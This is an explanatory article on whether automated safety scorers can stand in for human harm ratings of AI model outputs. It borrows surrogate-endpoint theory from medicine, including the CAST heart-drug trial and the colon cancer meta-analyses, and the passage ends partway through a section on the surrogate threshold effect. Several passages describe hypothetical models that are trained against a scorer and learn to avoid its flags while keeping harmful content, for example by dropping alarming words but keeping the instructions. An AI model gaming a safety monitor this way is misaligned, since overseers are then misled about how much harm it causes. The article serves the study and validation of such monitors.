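# When automated safety scorers can replace human ratings of harm in AI model outputs

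## What safety scorers do and what standing in for human judgment means

A safety scorer is a learned system that scores how harmful an AI model's output is. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run scorers over thousands of answers at a time to find out how often a model gives harmful answers, to check whether a new version is safer than the old one, and to decide which answers to reward in training. Ideally, they would use human harm ratings for each of these purposes. A human harm rating is a person's judgment, under a written rubric, of how harmful an output is, and the score stands in for it. Much of the statistical theory of this kind of substitution comes from medicine, which has long used it. Drug trials often measure blood pressure or tumour growth in place of strokes or deaths.

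### How a scorer works

Researchers also call these systems guard models, judges or autograders. Most are either fine-tuned classifiers or prompted language models.

To build a fine-tuned classifier, developers usually write a safety policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under it, and train the classifier to tell them apart, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the examples, so changing the policy means retraining. A prompted language model receives the policy as text, along with the content, every time it runs, so developers can revise the policy without retraining. It can also return its reasoning with the label. This approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform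 its own policy-based model. In some areas the company uses both, with small, fast classifiers selecting content for a slower reasoning model to review.

A scorer's input is often simple. The template for *ExpGuard* (2026), a scorer for specialised domains, consists of thirteen categories of unsafe content, the conversation, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Other scorers return a probability or a grade, and the evaluator picks a threshold. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as mental health counsellors, uses a severity scale from 1 to 5 and counts scores of 2 or more as harmful.

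*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates prompt moderation (is the request unsafe?) from response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?). Only response moderation corresponds to a human harm rating of an output. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model declines, the output is safe even though the request is not. A scorer that relies on alarming words in the request will wrongly rate that refusal as unsafe.

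Developers accept such errors mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a language model as a grader, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, one rubric in one prompt, did best. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. This explains the appeal of automated graders, but it doesn't settle whether they can replace human ratings of harm, because the study covered open-ended tasks in general and the human graders were not experts. OpenAI used language models as graders when it tested GPT-5 for disallowed content.

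### Surrogate, outcome and the chain to harm in the world

A surrogate is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. For example, a drug for high blood pressure is meant to prevent strokes, but a trial that counts strokes needs many patients and takes years, while one that measures blood pressure can finish in months. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describe a case in which blood pressure two months into the trial stands in for stroke, heart disease and death. They cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main measure, depending on the disease and the definition.

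US regulators accept some surrogates, such as blood pressure, without further proof of benefit. To qualify, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a surrogate needs evidence that an effect on it reliably predicts an effect on the outcome. This usually takes a clear biological mechanism and several randomised trials. Showing that patients with better readings tend to do better is not enough. Doctors learned this from heart-rhythm drugs that improved the readings while more patients died.

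In AI evaluation, the score is the surrogate and the human harm rating is the outcome. The intervention is the change whose effect someone wants to measure, such as a new model version or a safety training method. Its effect is the average difference it makes to the score or the rating.

The human harm rating is itself a stand-in for harm in the world, which depends on who asked, whether the answer was correct, and what the person could have found or done without it. Using a safety scorer therefore relies on two links, one from score to human rating and one from human rating to harm in the world. Most of what follows concerns the first link, where researchers can measure both ends on the same outputs. The second link is much harder to observe, and it can also fail, for instance when raters mark down an answer that only sounds dangerous. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and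 colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language-model judges generally. Researchers usually defend such judges by showing that they correlate with human ratings, but that correlation is weak evidence if the ratings themselves are poor.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed rate

Suppose people have rated each output harmful or harmless, and the scorer has flagged or passed it. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that the scorer flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people rated harmful.

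If p is the true harm rate, the scorer correctly flags a share Se × p of all outputs. It also wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − p of the total. Together:

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose a scorer is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, and a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the scorer flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless answers. The measured harm rate is therefore 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct.

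Harmless answers are so numerous that even a decent scorer's small error rate on them outweighs everything else. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect scorer overstates low rates and understates high ones. Well-behaved models have low rates of harm. In the test data of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the prompt-response pairs are harmful. A small classifier working from the prompts alone caught 45% of those pairs, with a precision of 38%.

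Anyone who knows Se and Sp can run the formula backwards, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 1%, which is the true rate. But Se and Sp are themselves estimates. If the specificity were really 94%, the scorer would report 6.9%, and someone who still assumed 95% would "correct" that to 2.1%, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity would double the estimated harm rate.

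Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a harmful output. Some developers report the complement, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does with its "defender success rate". In its tests with several attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance on every one, so a single false flag counts as a failure. If an attacker makes 20 attempts per request against a model that never gives a harmful answer, a scorer with a specificity of 95% will still flag at least one attempt on 64% of the requests, assuming the false flags occur independently.

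### Agreement corrected for chance

Many papers give none of these figures and report instead how often the scorer and a person agree. Raw agreement flatters a scorer when harm is rare, because one that passes everything will agree with people 99% of the time if 99% of outputs are harmless. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

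A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports results from two scorers that labelled the same 250 answers. One flagged 21 as unsafe and the other 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the answers. Two scorers flagging at random at those rates would agree 85.3% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, giving (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. The figures also imply that only 14 answers were flagged by both scorers, even though their totals were similar.

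The drop from percent agreement to kappa can be steeper. In *MHSafeEval*, the scorer and the human annotators agreed on 77.9% to 86.8% of the dialogues, but the kappas were between 0.33 and 0.39.

Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing. On a graded scale, it can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

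Kappa depends on how common harm is in the sample, which is an important weakness here. The table shows results for one scorer, with sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 95%, across samples with different true harm rates.

| True harm rate | Rate the scorer reports | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 0.26 |
| 3.6% | 8.2% | 42% | 0.56 |
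| 10% | 14% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 |

The scorer is the same in every row. A researcher who validates it on a sample that is half harmful will report a kappa of 0.90, but a user who then runs it on ordinary traffic will find that most of its flags are wrong. Validation samples often contain a high share of harmful answers because a random sample may contain hardly any. *Single Canonical Prompts* also compared its main scorer with a human annotator, on 185 answers chosen to over-represent unsafe ones, and obtained a kappa of 0.86. That selection probably raised the kappa.

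People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any scorer can match their ratings. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali conversations, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.59 with each other on 300 answers. The scorer had a kappa of 0.67 with one of them and 0.56 with the other. By this measure it was about as good as a third annotator, although the figures don't show whether it made errors on the same answers as they did.

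### Three uses of a score

How much accuracy is enough depends on what the developer does with the score.

One use of a safety scorer is to estimate a single model's harm rate. This requires measuring the scorer's sensitivity and specificity on a sample of that model's outputs that people have also rated. The sample must be large enough to estimate both precisely, especially specificity. The resulting harm rate holds for the prompts in the test, but not necessarily for others. OpenAI, for example, builds its production benchmarks from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic.

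Comparing two versions of a model may be easier because the scorer's errors can partly cancel. If the scorer makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), which is too small but has the right sign. The results of *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) are somewhat encouraging. Its scorers often disagreed about individual answers, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 for some pairs, but the trends were generally consistent when averaged over many samples.

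If the error rates differ between versions, the comparison can rank the versions in the wrong order. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 2%, but the new one's plainer style raises the scorer's specificity from 95% to 97%. The scorer will flag 5.9% of the old version's answers and 4.8% of the new one's, so the more harmful model looks safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data, though with scorers that graded exam answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, one scorer's value of (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting a comparison of the two models with one shared set of error rates could give a confident result with the wrong sign.

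Differences between model versions are often small enough for uneven grading errors to matter. On harmful requests, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, both without a system prompt. If the grading wrongly flagged harmless answers from Claude Fable 5.1 two percentage points more often than those from Claude Opus 5, that alone could produce such a gap.

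The most demanding use of a scorer is to select or train outputs for a good score. The scorer's errors are then no longer just noise, because selection and training favor the harmful outputs it wrongly passes. Suppose every answer a model can give to a request is harmful. A scorer with 95% sensitivity passes one in twenty, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps one that passes will almost always find one, and it will be harmful. Measuring sensitivity on ordinary outputs doesn't reveal this problem, because selection changes which outputs the developer ends up with. The evidence has to include human ratings of outputs that have already been through the selection or training.

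The nine cases below, two from medicine and seven from AI and online experiments, relate to three questions. What evidence does a developer need before replacing human harm ratings with a score? How does the gap between score and rating grow as selection and training optimize the score more strongly? Which study designs detect that gap early enough to act on it?

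## Heart-rhythm drugs: a surrogate that improved while deaths rose

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. The extra beats were the surrogate and death was the outcome.

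### The trial and its deaths

Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to randomize 4,400 patients, according to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had recently had a heart attack, and their extra beats caused no symptoms or only mild ones. In an initial open-label phase, doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the required suppression as 80–90%. Only patients who reached it on at least one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) entered the randomized phase, where they received either a drug or a placebo.

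This made CAST a strong test of the surrogate. A drug had already suppressed the extra beats of every patient in the randomized phase, so if suppression saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that arrhythmic deaths were by then 3.6 times as common on the two drugs as on placebo. They found this especially surprising because the patients' risk of such a death had been only moderate. The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the following totals by cause.

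| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Of the 37 extra deaths, 27 were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for side effects would have had little warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the harm.

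*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second phase, CAST-II, which continued testing moricizine but changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In August 1991 the investigators stopped that phase early, again because of excess deaths.

Before CAST, doctors had good evidence that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer and that the drugs reduced extra beats. Both were true, but it didn't follow that the drugs would help patients live longer. Similarly, a developer may know that flagged answers are usually harmful and that a new model version gets fewer flags, but it doesn't follow that the new version gives fewer harmful answers.

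### How a surrogate can fail

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four ways this inference can fail.

The surrogate may not be on the causal pathway to the outcome. Extra beats might be a sign of a badly damaged heart and not the reason patients die, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. Or there may be several pathways to the outcome, and the drug acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate, so the surrogate exaggerates the benefit. The drug may also work by a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, or to which the surrogate is insensitive, and researchers may then discard a useful drug. Finally, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease. This last explanation fits CAST best, since a drug that merely failed to help would not have more than doubled the death rate.

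A safety scorer reads an answer that the model has already written, so the score is never on the causal pathway to harm, and lowering it can't make that answer less harmful. The score and the human harm rating both depend on the text, and they move together only while the features the scorer detects occur alongside the features people object to. Training can change one set of features without the other. For instance, a model might drop the alarming vocabulary and keep the instructions.

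### Prentice's conditions

The same year the investigators stopped the first two drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). At the time, researchers often called a measure a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

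Write Z for the intervention, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. The central condition is that once S is known, Z carries no further information about Y:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In CAST, this would mean that patients with the same number of extra beats had the same risk of death whether they were taking the drug or the placebo. To see why the condition matters, split the outcome rate under each treatment by the value of the surrogate:

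P(Y | Z) = sum over s of P(Y | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the central condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can change the outcome only by changing how often each value of the surrogate occurs. If the treatment doesn't change those frequencies, it has no effect on the outcome.

Prentice also required that the surrogate be related to the outcome, since otherwise a change in it would mean nothing. And the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out, with some raising the risk and others lowering it by the same amount. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's full set of conditions is equivalent to the definition only for yes/no measures.

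His example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the central condition is. Suppose researchers count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Among women without such a diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer must then be the same with and without screening, which requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough to leave out only cancers with minimal risk. The death rate must also be the same with and without screening among women who have the diagnosis. That conflicts with the first requirement, because it needs a definition narrow enough that screening no longer makes any difference once a cancer counts as advanced. A threshold on a safety score raises a similar difficulty, because harm must be equally common across model versions among outputs above the threshold, and also among outputs below it.

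A surrogate in this sense is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice wrote that blood pressure might serve for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates, and pointed to a large trial in which the treated group smoked less and had lower blood pressure and cholesterol, but did not have the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

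Before CAST, doctors knew that extra beats were related to death, which is the easier requirement. They could not have tested the central condition, because that takes a randomized trial that records deaths, and CAST was that trial. Its results show that the central condition failed, because if risk had depended only on the number of extra beats, and had risen with it, patients on the drugs would have died less often. Doctors could still have used the condition beforehand to see that they were assuming the drugs had no other effect on survival.

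The assumption is just as strong for software. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that it requires the treatment not to affect the outcome directly or through anything unmeasured. They consider it more plausible when the surrogate combines several relevant variables. One of their difficult cases is a surrogate that is only a proxy for the real, unobserved cause, as a safety score is for what the answer contains.

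### The proportion of the effect explained

A surrogate that captures most of an effect might still be useful, so statisticians looked for a way to measure how much it captures. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, once as it stands and once after adjusting for the surrogate:

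proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If the surrogate accounts for everything, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1. If adjusting changes nothing, the proportion is 0.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo. In a logistic regression, the drug's effect was −0.261, and shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol one year into the trial. By this estimate, cholesterol explained 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 50%, of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so cholesterol might have explained as little as 7% of the effect or all of it.

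The interval is so wide because the estimate is a ratio whose denominator is the drug's unadjusted effect, which was only 2.1 times its standard error. The effect could have been close to zero, and dividing by something close to zero can give almost any answer. Freedman and his co-authors concluded that the unadjusted effect usually needs to be at least four times its standard error, which few trials are large enough to achieve. They calculated that in a trial that large, even a perfect surrogate would have a 92% chance of being shown to explain at least half the effect, but only a 25% chance of being shown to explain at least three quarters.

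The measure also isn't a true proportion, since it is negative when the adjusted effect is larger than the unadjusted one and above 1 when adjustment reverses the sign of the effect. A negative value can be informative, because it arises when the treatment helps through the surrogate and does more harm in some other way, or the reverse. But like Prentice's central condition, the measure requires outcome data from the trial in question, so it could have described the problem in CAST but not predicted it.

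### Principal surrogacy

Both methods compare patients who have the same value of the surrogate during treatment. This can mislead because randomization makes the two groups comparable as a whole, but not these subgroups. In CAST, a placebo patient with very few extra beats had few without the drug, while a patient on the drug might have had few only because the drug suppressed them. Their hearts may have been quite different to begin with.

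Frangakis and Rubin (2002) avoided the problem by classifying patients by two values of the surrogate: the one they would have on treatment, S(1), and the one they would have without it, S(0). Treatment doesn't change a patient's pair of values, so the randomized groups remain comparable within each class, or principal stratum. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, if a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged, and some effect in those whose surrogate it changes. Frangakis and Rubin called the first requirement causal necessity, which *Informed decision‐making* defines as the treatment affecting the outcome only where it affects the surrogate. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens turned the idea into a surface that relates the effect on the surrogate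 to the effect on the outcome.

Nobody can observe both values, because a patient takes either the drug or the placebo. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomized trials would not reveal how the two effects are related in individual patients. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the unobserved results. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose one cautious way to do this in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. Their method considers a range of possible relations between the observed and unobserved results and rates the surrogate by the worst of them. If the data are compatible with the surrogate pointing the wrong way, the rating shrinks towards zero.

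CAST came unusually close to observing each patient's surrogate both with and without a drug. Doctors knew how many extra beats each patient had without one, and the open-label phase had shown how those beats responded to a drug, even in patients who later received placebo. Because CAST excluded patients who didn't respond, nearly everyone in it belonged to the group whose surrogate the drug changes, and in that group the drugs increased deaths. This satisfies the requirement of "some effect" on the outcome, which can be in either direction. Gilbert and Hudgens's surface would have shown the harm, though again only after the deaths. The exclusion also means that CAST's results can't show whether causal necessity held.

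### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They showed that a treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. This can happen even when the surrogate meets Prentice's criteria or those of principal surrogacy, or when it is a "strong" surrogate, one through which the treatment's entire effect passes.

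*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives a numerical example with yes/no measures. The treatment raises the share of people with a good surrogate by 62 percentage points, and having a good surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points on average. Yet the treatment lowers the share of good outcomes by 4.9 points. Such averages can mislead when many people's surrogates improve but they gain little from it, while the surrogate gets worse in a smaller group for whom it matters much more. The paper also constructs two situations, one with the paradox and one without, that produce identical observed data, so no analysis of that data could tell them apart.

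VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, proved that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three conditions holds: the treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate; something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, distorting the relation between them; or the treatment improves the surrogate in people other than those who benefit from a better surrogate.

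Other researchers have looked for conditions under which a good effect on the surrogate guarantees a good effect on the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that are sufficient together. Adapted to a safety scorer, where lower is better for both score and harm, they are:

1. Answers with higher scores are more likely to be harmful.
2. At every possible threshold, the new version has no more answers above it than the old version.
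3. At any given score, the new version's answers are no more likely to be harmful than the old version's.

The second condition is stricter than a lower average. Suppose a scorer grades answers 1, 3 or 5, and people rate 1% of the ones, 5% of the threes and 90% of the fives harmful, whichever version wrote them. The old version gets 70% ones, 29% threes and 1% fives. The new one gets 90% ones, 6% threes and 4% fives. The average score falls from 1.62 to 1.28, but the share of harmful answers rises from 3.1% to 4.8%. Prentice's central condition holds exactly in this example. The developer's mistake is looking only at the average, since comparing the full distributions would have revealed the additional fives.

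A developer can check the first two conditions fairly easily, and the second requires only the scores. The third requires human ratings of the new version's answers, which the developer hoped to avoid. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine. An earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome, a new study measures only the surrogate, and researchers want a guarantee that the new treatment does no harm. Checking the conditions in the earlier study doesn't provide that guarantee unless the relations found there also hold in the new one. A failed check doesn't prove there is a problem either, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) makes this point about an early version of the conditions from 2002.

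### The paradox in a safety scorer

Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model to avoid a scorer's flags, then compares it with the old one on the same 10,000 requests. People also rate every answer.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful among flagged | 800 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unflagged answers | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmful among unflagged | 90 (1%) | 882 (9%) |
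| Harmful in total | 890 (8.9%) | 1,042 (10.4%) |

The flag rate falls from 10% in version 1 to 2% in version 2, yet version 2 gives more harmful answers. This happens even though flagged answers are far more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones in both versions.

Prentice's easier requirements hold, because flags are related to harm and the new version changes how often answers are flagged. His central condition holds for flagged answers, 80% of which are harmful in both versions, but fails for unflagged answers, where the harmful share rises from 1% to 9%. A developer who assumed that version 1's rates still applied would predict 160 harmful answers among the flagged and 98 among the unflagged, or 2.6% of all answers, which is a quarter of the true figure.

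Checking flagged answers by hand would not reveal this, because the scorer's precision is 80% for both versions. To detect the drop in sensitivity from 90% to 15%, the developer needs people to rate a random sample of the answers that passed. Among 200 such answers from each version, they should find about 2 harmful ones from version 1 and about 18 from version 2, a difference too large to be due to chance.

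Version 2 raises the harm rate by 1.5 percentage points overall. The increase is 7.5 points when flag status is held fixed and both versions are given the average of their flag rates. Freedman's measure, the proportion explained, is therefore 1 − 7.5/1.5, or about −4, which is far outside its intended range. The fall in flags alone would predict a large drop in harm, but the increase in harm among unflagged answers more than cancels it.

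A developer also has an advantage over a doctor in testing principal surrogacy, because both versions of a model can answer the same request, while a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo. The developer can group requests by which versions' answers were flagged, then compare the human ratings within each group. Suppose 200 requests lead to a flag on both versions, 800 only on version 1, and 9,000 on neither. Version 1 gave harmful answers to 640 of the 800. If version 2 also gives 640 harmful answers to those requests, now unflagged, the training has removed the flags without reducing the harm in that group. Version 2's other 242 unflagged harmful answers would then be among the 9,000 requests flagged on neither version, where version 1 had only 90. Causal necessity fails as well, since harm has increased where the flags didn't change. Models usually answer with some randomness,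 so a real comparison would need several answers per request.

A scorer that works well can also fail Prentice's central condition. Suppose a training method cuts the true harm rate from 10% to 1%, while the sensitivity and specificity of the scorer from the earlier table both stay at 95%. The flag rate correctly falls, but precision also falls, from 68% to 16%, so the scorer fails the condition. For comparing versions, it is more useful to check whether sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

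Either check covers only the two versions that people rated. Another training method could change the relation between score and harm differently, just as a surrogate that is valid for one class of drug may fail for another. Medical statisticians began to validate surrogates across many trials for this reason.

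## Colon cancer trials: testing a surrogate across many studies

Surgeons can often remove an early colon cancer, but cells left behind may grow into a new tumour months or years later, so many patients have chemotherapy after the operation. Trials of these drugs traditionally measured overall survival, the time until death from any cause, and followed patients for about five years. Researchers can get an answer sooner by measuring disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. They could test it unusually well as a surrogate for overall survival because many randomized trials had recorded both.

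### Comparing effects in 18 trials

In *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005) pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials to test whether disease-free survival at three years could replace overall survival at five. Some trials tested several treatments, so the data contained 25 comparisons between an experimental treatment and a control.

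The course of the disease made this plausible. About 80% of recurrences happened in the first three years, and half of the patients who relapsed died within 12 months. Of those who relapsed by year three, 91% died before year five. A drug that prevented early recurrences should therefore also have prevented deaths.

Cancer trials usually express an effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means that patients on the drug die at a rate 20% lower than patients in the control group. Across the 25 comparisons, the hazard ratios for disease-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.92, and significance tests on the two measures gave the same result in 23. Sargent and colleagues concluded that disease-free survival was a suitable surrogate in trials of fluorouracil-based chemotherapy,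 but warned that a barely significant gain in it might not become a significant gain in overall survival.

Each comparison contributes one point to that correlation, however many patients it enrolled. The correlation therefore measures something different from what doctors had studied before CAST, which was whether patients with better readings live longer. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because disease-free survival also counts deaths.

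### How the method works

Daniels and Hughes proposed a method of this kind in 1997 for trials of HIV drugs, with CD4 immune cell counts as the surrogate for AIDS or death. Their method used each trial's estimated effects. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed a version that uses individual patients' records and measures two kinds of association separately.

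A study of interferon for an eye disease shows why one trial isn't enough. The surrogate was change in vision at six months, and the true outcome was change at one year. Within the treatment groups, the two changes had a correlation of 0.74 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.81). But the ratio of the drug's effect at one year to its effect at six months could have been anywhere from −0.46 to 3.49. A larger trial would have narrowed that range, but predicting another trial's result from the ratio would still have meant drawing a line through the origin and a single point.

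With several trials, the analysis has two stages. In the first, researchers estimate both effects in every trial. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 on the treatment and 0 on the control:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

Y_ij = μ_Yi + β_i Z_ij + ε_Yij

Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is its effect on the outcome. The last terms are the patient's deviations from the average of the group. If patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also do better on the outcome, these deviations are correlated. Writing σ_SS and σ_YY for their variances and σ_SY for their covariance, the individual-level association is:

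R²_individual = σ_SY² / (σ_SS × σ_YY)

The second stage treats the pairs (α_i, β_i) as draws from a joint distribution. The effects on the surrogate vary between trials with variance d_aa, the effects on the outcome with variance d_bb, and the two have covariance d_ab. In its simplest form, which ignores differences between the control groups, the trial-level measure is:

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb)

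This is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects can predict, and it must be high for trial-level surrogacy. For survival times, researchers measure effects as log hazard ratios and use a different statistical model for the individual-level association, but the analysis still has two stages.

Plotting the estimated effects against each other can mislead, because both estimates come from the same patients. Even if none of the drugs does anything, chance will put slightly healthier patients in one group, and that group will look better on both measures. With n patients in each group, the covariance between the estimated effects is d_ab + 2σ_SY/n, so a strong individual-level association can produce a trial-level association where none exists. The joint model separates the two terms. Larger trials reduce this problem, but they can't make up for having too few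 trials. Buyse and colleagues had only four trials for their ovarian cancer example, and had to split two of them by treatment centre to get 50 units for the analysis.

### Strong association in patients, none across trials

The table shows four invented trials. In each one, 40% of the control patients have tumours that shrink, and 44% are alive after five years. Five-year survival is 80% among control patients whose tumours shrink and 20% among the others.

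| Trial | Tumour shrinks on the drug | Alive, tumour shrank | Alive, tumour did not shrink | Alive, all on the drug | Effect on shrinkage (points) | Effect on survival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 79% | 19% | 46% | +5 | +2 |
| B | 50% | 78% | 18% | 48% | +10 | +4 |
| C | 55% | 72% | 12% | 45% | +15 | +1 |
| D | 60% | 71% | 11% | 47% | +20 | +3 |

In every treatment group, patients whose tumours shrink are 60 percentage points more likely to survive than those whose tumours don't, a correlation of about 0.6. But the correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero, so the trial-level R² is also zero. If shrinkage itself caused the 60-point advantage, the drugs would have raised survival by 3, 6, 9 and 12 points. Instead, they mostly shrank tumours without much changing those patients' chances of survival. A drug company therefore couldn't use shrinkage to choose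 between these drugs, even though a doctor could use it to tell a patient what to expect.

Breast cancer provides a real example. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Recurrence, progression or death occurred at less than half the rate in patients with a complete response as in the others (hazard ratio 0.44). The trial-level R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

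Critics objected that the analysis included only 12 trials, covered widely varying treatments and combined different types of breast cancer. Some argued that the individual-level association alone was enough for complete response to count as a surrogate. The objections are reasons to doubt that the trial-level figure applies to every type of breast cancer, but the individual-level association still isn't evidence about treatment effects.

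Direct effects of the drug and differences between patients can explain this pattern, as they could in CAST. Buyse and colleagues add that doctors may act on the surrogate. If they treat patients without a complete response more aggressively, the group with fewer complete responses may live just as long. The trial-level association can then disappear even if the drug affects survival only through the surrogate. Something similar could happen when a developer repairs whatever a safety scorer flags, because a version with more flags will get more repairs.

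### The surrogate threshold effect

In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a measure that, unlike R², researchers can use to decide what to conclude from the next trial. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome.

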